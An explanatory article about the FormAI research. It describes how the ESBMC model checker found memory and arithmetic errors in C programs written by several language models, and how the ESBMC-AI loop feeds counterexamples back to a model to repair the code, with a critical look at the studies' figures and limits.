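One of their examples shows how ordinary the errors can be. They asked GPT-3.5 for a small program that adds two numbers. Without its messages to the user, the program amounts to this:

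```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void) {
    int a, b;
    scanf("%d", &a);
    scanf("%d", &b);
    printf("%d\n", a + b);
    return 0;
}
```

An `int` usually has 32 bits, so its largest value is 2,147,483,647. If the user enters that number and 1, the sum doesn't fit, and the program typically prints −2147483648. When the group asked for a secure version, the model added a check that the user had typed an integer, but the sum could still overflow.

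For the full dataset, ESBMC had 30 seconds per program and followed each loop only once. The group got results for 106,139 programs. The others crashed the checker or failed to compile with its compiler. ESBMC found errors in 57,389 programs (51.24% of the whole dataset and 54% of those with results). The remaining programs may still contain errors, because the checker ran out of time on some and missed errors that appear only on a loop's second pass.

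ESBMC reported 197,800 errors. Almost half, 88,049, were buffer overflows in functions that read input. In a typical case, a program reserves space for nine letters but accepts a word of any length, so a longer word overwrites neighbouring memory. Another 31,829 were uses of a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and 24,702 were pointers that reached outside an array. Arithmetic overflows like the one above accounted for 23,312.

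### Nine models compared

The 2024 follow-up dealt with two weaknesses of the original, its single model and its shallow search. Tihanyi and colleagues removed 20,469 near-duplicates from their 331,000 programs. They let ESBMC run for up to 500 seconds per program and set no limit on the number of passes through a loop. ESBMC found errors in 192,757 of the remaining 310,531 programs, or 62.07%. It completed its search without finding an error in only 8.27%, and it ran out of time on nearly all the others.

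| Model | Errors found | Search complete, no errors | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% |
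| Llama2-13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% |

The figure for GPT-3.5 alone rose from 54% to 65% of the programs with results, so the rise from 51% to 62% does not mean that the additional models were worse. The deeper search probably explains most of the increase, although the group also left out programs shorter than 50 lines.

The ranking is not very firm either. GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest share of flawed programs but also the most timeouts. Among its programs that got a verdict, 93% were flawed, the highest share of any model. That measure is harsh because a single error fails a program, while a clean result requires a complete search. GPT-4o-mini had the fewest errors per line of the eight models ranked that way, with about one error in 61 lines against one in 23 for Gemma-7B. The authors named no overall winner. TII's own Falcon models ranked in the middle.

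Null pointers were now the most common error, at 38% of the total, followed by buffer overflows in the input function `scanf` at 28%. The group counted 765,366 errors, or about 2.5 per file across all files. The average it reported, 3.97 per file, covers only flawed files.

Newer models have long since replaced all nine. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) still cites both FormAI papers, but their percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models; finding out would require running the same test again.

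### What the percentages leave open

Unlike most real software, FormAI programs are short and self-contained, and some are written in odd styles. In the 2023 paper, Tihanyi and colleagues defended the short programs by arguing that developers mainly used AI for small programs and snippets. This was reasonable at the time, but models now write much larger pieces of software.

In the follow-up, the authors also compared the AI-written code with human code. They counted how often each of C's 32 keywords, such as `if` and `return`, appears per million lines, and found similar frequencies in BigVul, a collection of functions from real projects. This suggests that the models write ordinary-looking C, but it is weak evidence about errors, because a program can contain the usual number of `if` statements and still test the wrong conditions.

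The group did not give human programmers the same tasks and run ESBMC on their programs with the same settings, so the 62% figure cannot show whether the models wrote flawed code more often than people would. The experiments the group cites had mixed results. Perry and colleagues, at Stanford, found that programmers with an AI assistant were at higher risk of introducing security flaws. Sandoval and colleagues found about the same rate of flaws with and without an assistant, though they tested only one task.

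Not every detected error is a security hole, either. In the addition program, the person who types the huge number gets a wrong answer. The same overflow could be dangerous in a program that uses the sum to decide how much memory to reserve. The authors acknowledge that ESBMC reports safety problems as well as exploitable ones, and that an attack may need several weaknesses at once. They still call every program with an error "vulnerable", so it is safer to read that word in their headline figures as "contains at least one detected error".

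Some of the reported errors may also be false alarms. The 2023 paper claims that a counterexample rules these out, while the follow-up claims only that it minimises them. The weaker claim is better, since a counterexample is only as reliable as the checker's model of the C language. FormAI also exposed faults in ESBMC. The group reported seven from the first dataset and seventeen from the second, of which the developers had fixed thirteen by the time of the follow-up.

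The follow-up lists three vulnerabilities in an addition program written by GPT-4: an overflow in the sum and a buffer overflow at each of the two `scanf` calls. The buffer overflows look like false alarms, because `scanf` with the format `%d` stores a single integer of fixed size, so a long input has no buffer to overrun. A number that is too large can still cause a different kind of problem. If ESBMC labels many such calls this way, the `scanf` totals are too high. The programs are public, so other researchers could check.

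The authors also print a test that GPT-4 wrote when asked to prevent the overflow, and they say the test fails. But it is the standard test for this problem and would work if the program ran it before adding the numbers.

Other limits make the percentages too low. ESBMC looks for low-level errors, mostly in memory use and arithmetic. It does not detect bad encryption, design mistakes or SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. It is hard to say whether the missed flaws outnumber the false alarms unless someone checks a random sample by hand.

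### ESBMC-AI, the repair loop

ESBMC-AI uses the checker's report as instructions for a repair. Charalambous, Tihanyi and colleagues (2023), in *A New Era in Software Security*, described the loop in May 2023, a few months before the FormAI conference paper:

1. ESBMC checks the program.
2. If it finds an error, the tool sends the code and the counterexample to a language model and asks for corrected code.
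3. ESBMC checks the new code. If it finds another error, the new report goes back to the model, for up to ten attempts.

In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that used `scanf("%s", word)` to read a word of any length into a space for ten characters. Given ESBMC's report, the model changed the format to `%9s`, which reads at most nine characters and leaves room for the marker that ends a string in C.

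The report matters most when the code is misleading. The group gave the model a program with a function called "MD5", the name of an outdated hash function, and a variable called "password". The model criticised MD5 and the stored password, although the function did not compute MD5 and nothing used the password. The actual error was a multiplication that overflowed. Once the model had the report, it repaired the program in two rounds.

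Another example shows why arithmetic is better left to the checker. A program cubes 77 to get 456,533 and then squares the result. The model gave the square as 208,598,234,889 and said it would fit in a 32-bit integer, but that number is almost 100 times the limit. The square is also wrong. It should be 208,422,380,089, yet the authors describe the multiplication as successful.

For the first trial, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 short programs. ESBMC found input overflows in 413 and other errors in 123. The reported repair rate of "up to 80%" comes from much smaller samples. The group selected 20 programs with input overflows and repaired 16, and repaired 14 of another 20 selected for pointer errors. With only 20 programs, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. A clean result from ESBMC also doesn't show that the repaired program still does its original job.

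Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues (2025) presented a larger trial under the same title at the AST conference in Ottawa that April. They took 50,000 FormAI programs, found errors in 31,801 and used GPT-4o for the repairs. The published repair rates again come from a smaller sample (1,337 programs), but this time at least three human experts reviewed each patch. The table shows the results after one attempt, with rates calculated from the published counts.

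| Type of error | Repaired | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Array index too low | 174 of 182 | 96% |
| Input overflow (`scanf`) | 160 of 175 | 91% |
| Input overflow (`fscanf`) | 220 of 241 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 115 of 133 | 86% |
| Null pointer | 184 of 229 | 80% |
| Overflow in addition | 52 of 73 | 71% |
| "Forgotten memory" | 91 of 187 | 49% |
| Array index too high | 48 of 117 | 41% |

Overall, GPT-4o repaired 78% of the sample. Weighting each type by how often it occurred in the 50,000 programs gives about 77%, so the choice of samples did not distort the average much.

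An array index that is too low often comes from empty input. The program tries to delete the last character of a line that has none, and writes just before the start of the array. A simple check fixes this. Indexes that were too high were harder to repair because the model often added one to a limit, which left the same error one place further along. Additions were hard because a correct repair of the sum can leave another overflow, such as the multiplication in (A + B) × 1000. A second attempt raised the success rate for additions to 88%.

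Tihanyi and colleagues report that models repaired 80–90% of the errors when given the counterexamples, compared with only 31–37% without them. This is good evidence that the counterexamples help, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers do not break down the 31–37% figure by type of error, and three of the eight types in the table have repair rates below 80% even with the counterexamples.

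The check after each repair was also less thorough than the one used to label the programs. ESBMC was limited to ten seconds and followed each loop only once, so that the tool could respond while a programmer was working. A repaired program could therefore pass the check and still fail on a loop's second iteration. Running the longer check before accepting a patch would make sense for important code.

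### Other work with the same collaborators

Mohamed Amine Ferrag worked with Tihanyi at TII in 2023 and later moved to Guelma University. He led the work on SecureFalcon, a small model derived from TII's Falcon and trained partly on FormAI. It classifies C code as vulnerable or not. A trained classifier is much faster than a full search, but it gives no counterexample to support its answer and can learn the checker's mistakes from the labels.

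Tamas Bisztray, a co-author of both FormAI papers, also worked with Rebeka Tóth and László Erdődi on a study of PHP code written by a language model. PHP runs on web servers, where SQL injection and similar flaws are a major concern, so the study covers flaws that ESBMC cannot check for.

The group's review *Vulnerability Detection* (2025) covers formal verification, language models and combinations of the two, such as ESBMC-AI. Formal verification can prove that an error exists, but it is slow on large programs. Language models can comment on almost any code, but they may be wrong. In a combined system, the model can suggest a change and the formal verifier then checks it.

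Richard Dubniczky worked with Tihanyi and Bisztray on a 2024 benchmark that tests language models, focusing on their confidence in their answers. He and the group also wrote a 2026 paper for WOOT, a USENIX conference on offensive security, the study of how attacks work.

### Tihanyi's views on AI

In the 2024 follow-up, Tihanyi and his co-authors call it irresponsible to put AI-written code directly into production software without oversight from experienced engineers. They recommend checking the code for vulnerabilities first, and they want developers to train models to write code that handles memory more safely. They leave open whether retraining, fine-tuning or better prompts would work best.

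They do not think asking for secure code is enough. Their example of the failed overflow test is poor support for this. Their better argument is that tools that complete code as a programmer types leave little room for instructions, so the model has to write secure code by default.

Even a much lower error rate would justify checking AI-written code before using it in software where a single flaw could do serious harm.

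In the FormAI and ESBMC-AI papers, Tihanyi does not comment on wider AI risks, such as people losing control of advanced systems. He comes closest in the follow-up, where he and his co-authors cite work by Anwar and colleagues on the safety problems of language models, including social disruption and cybersecurity risks. They call these issues important but do not discuss them further.
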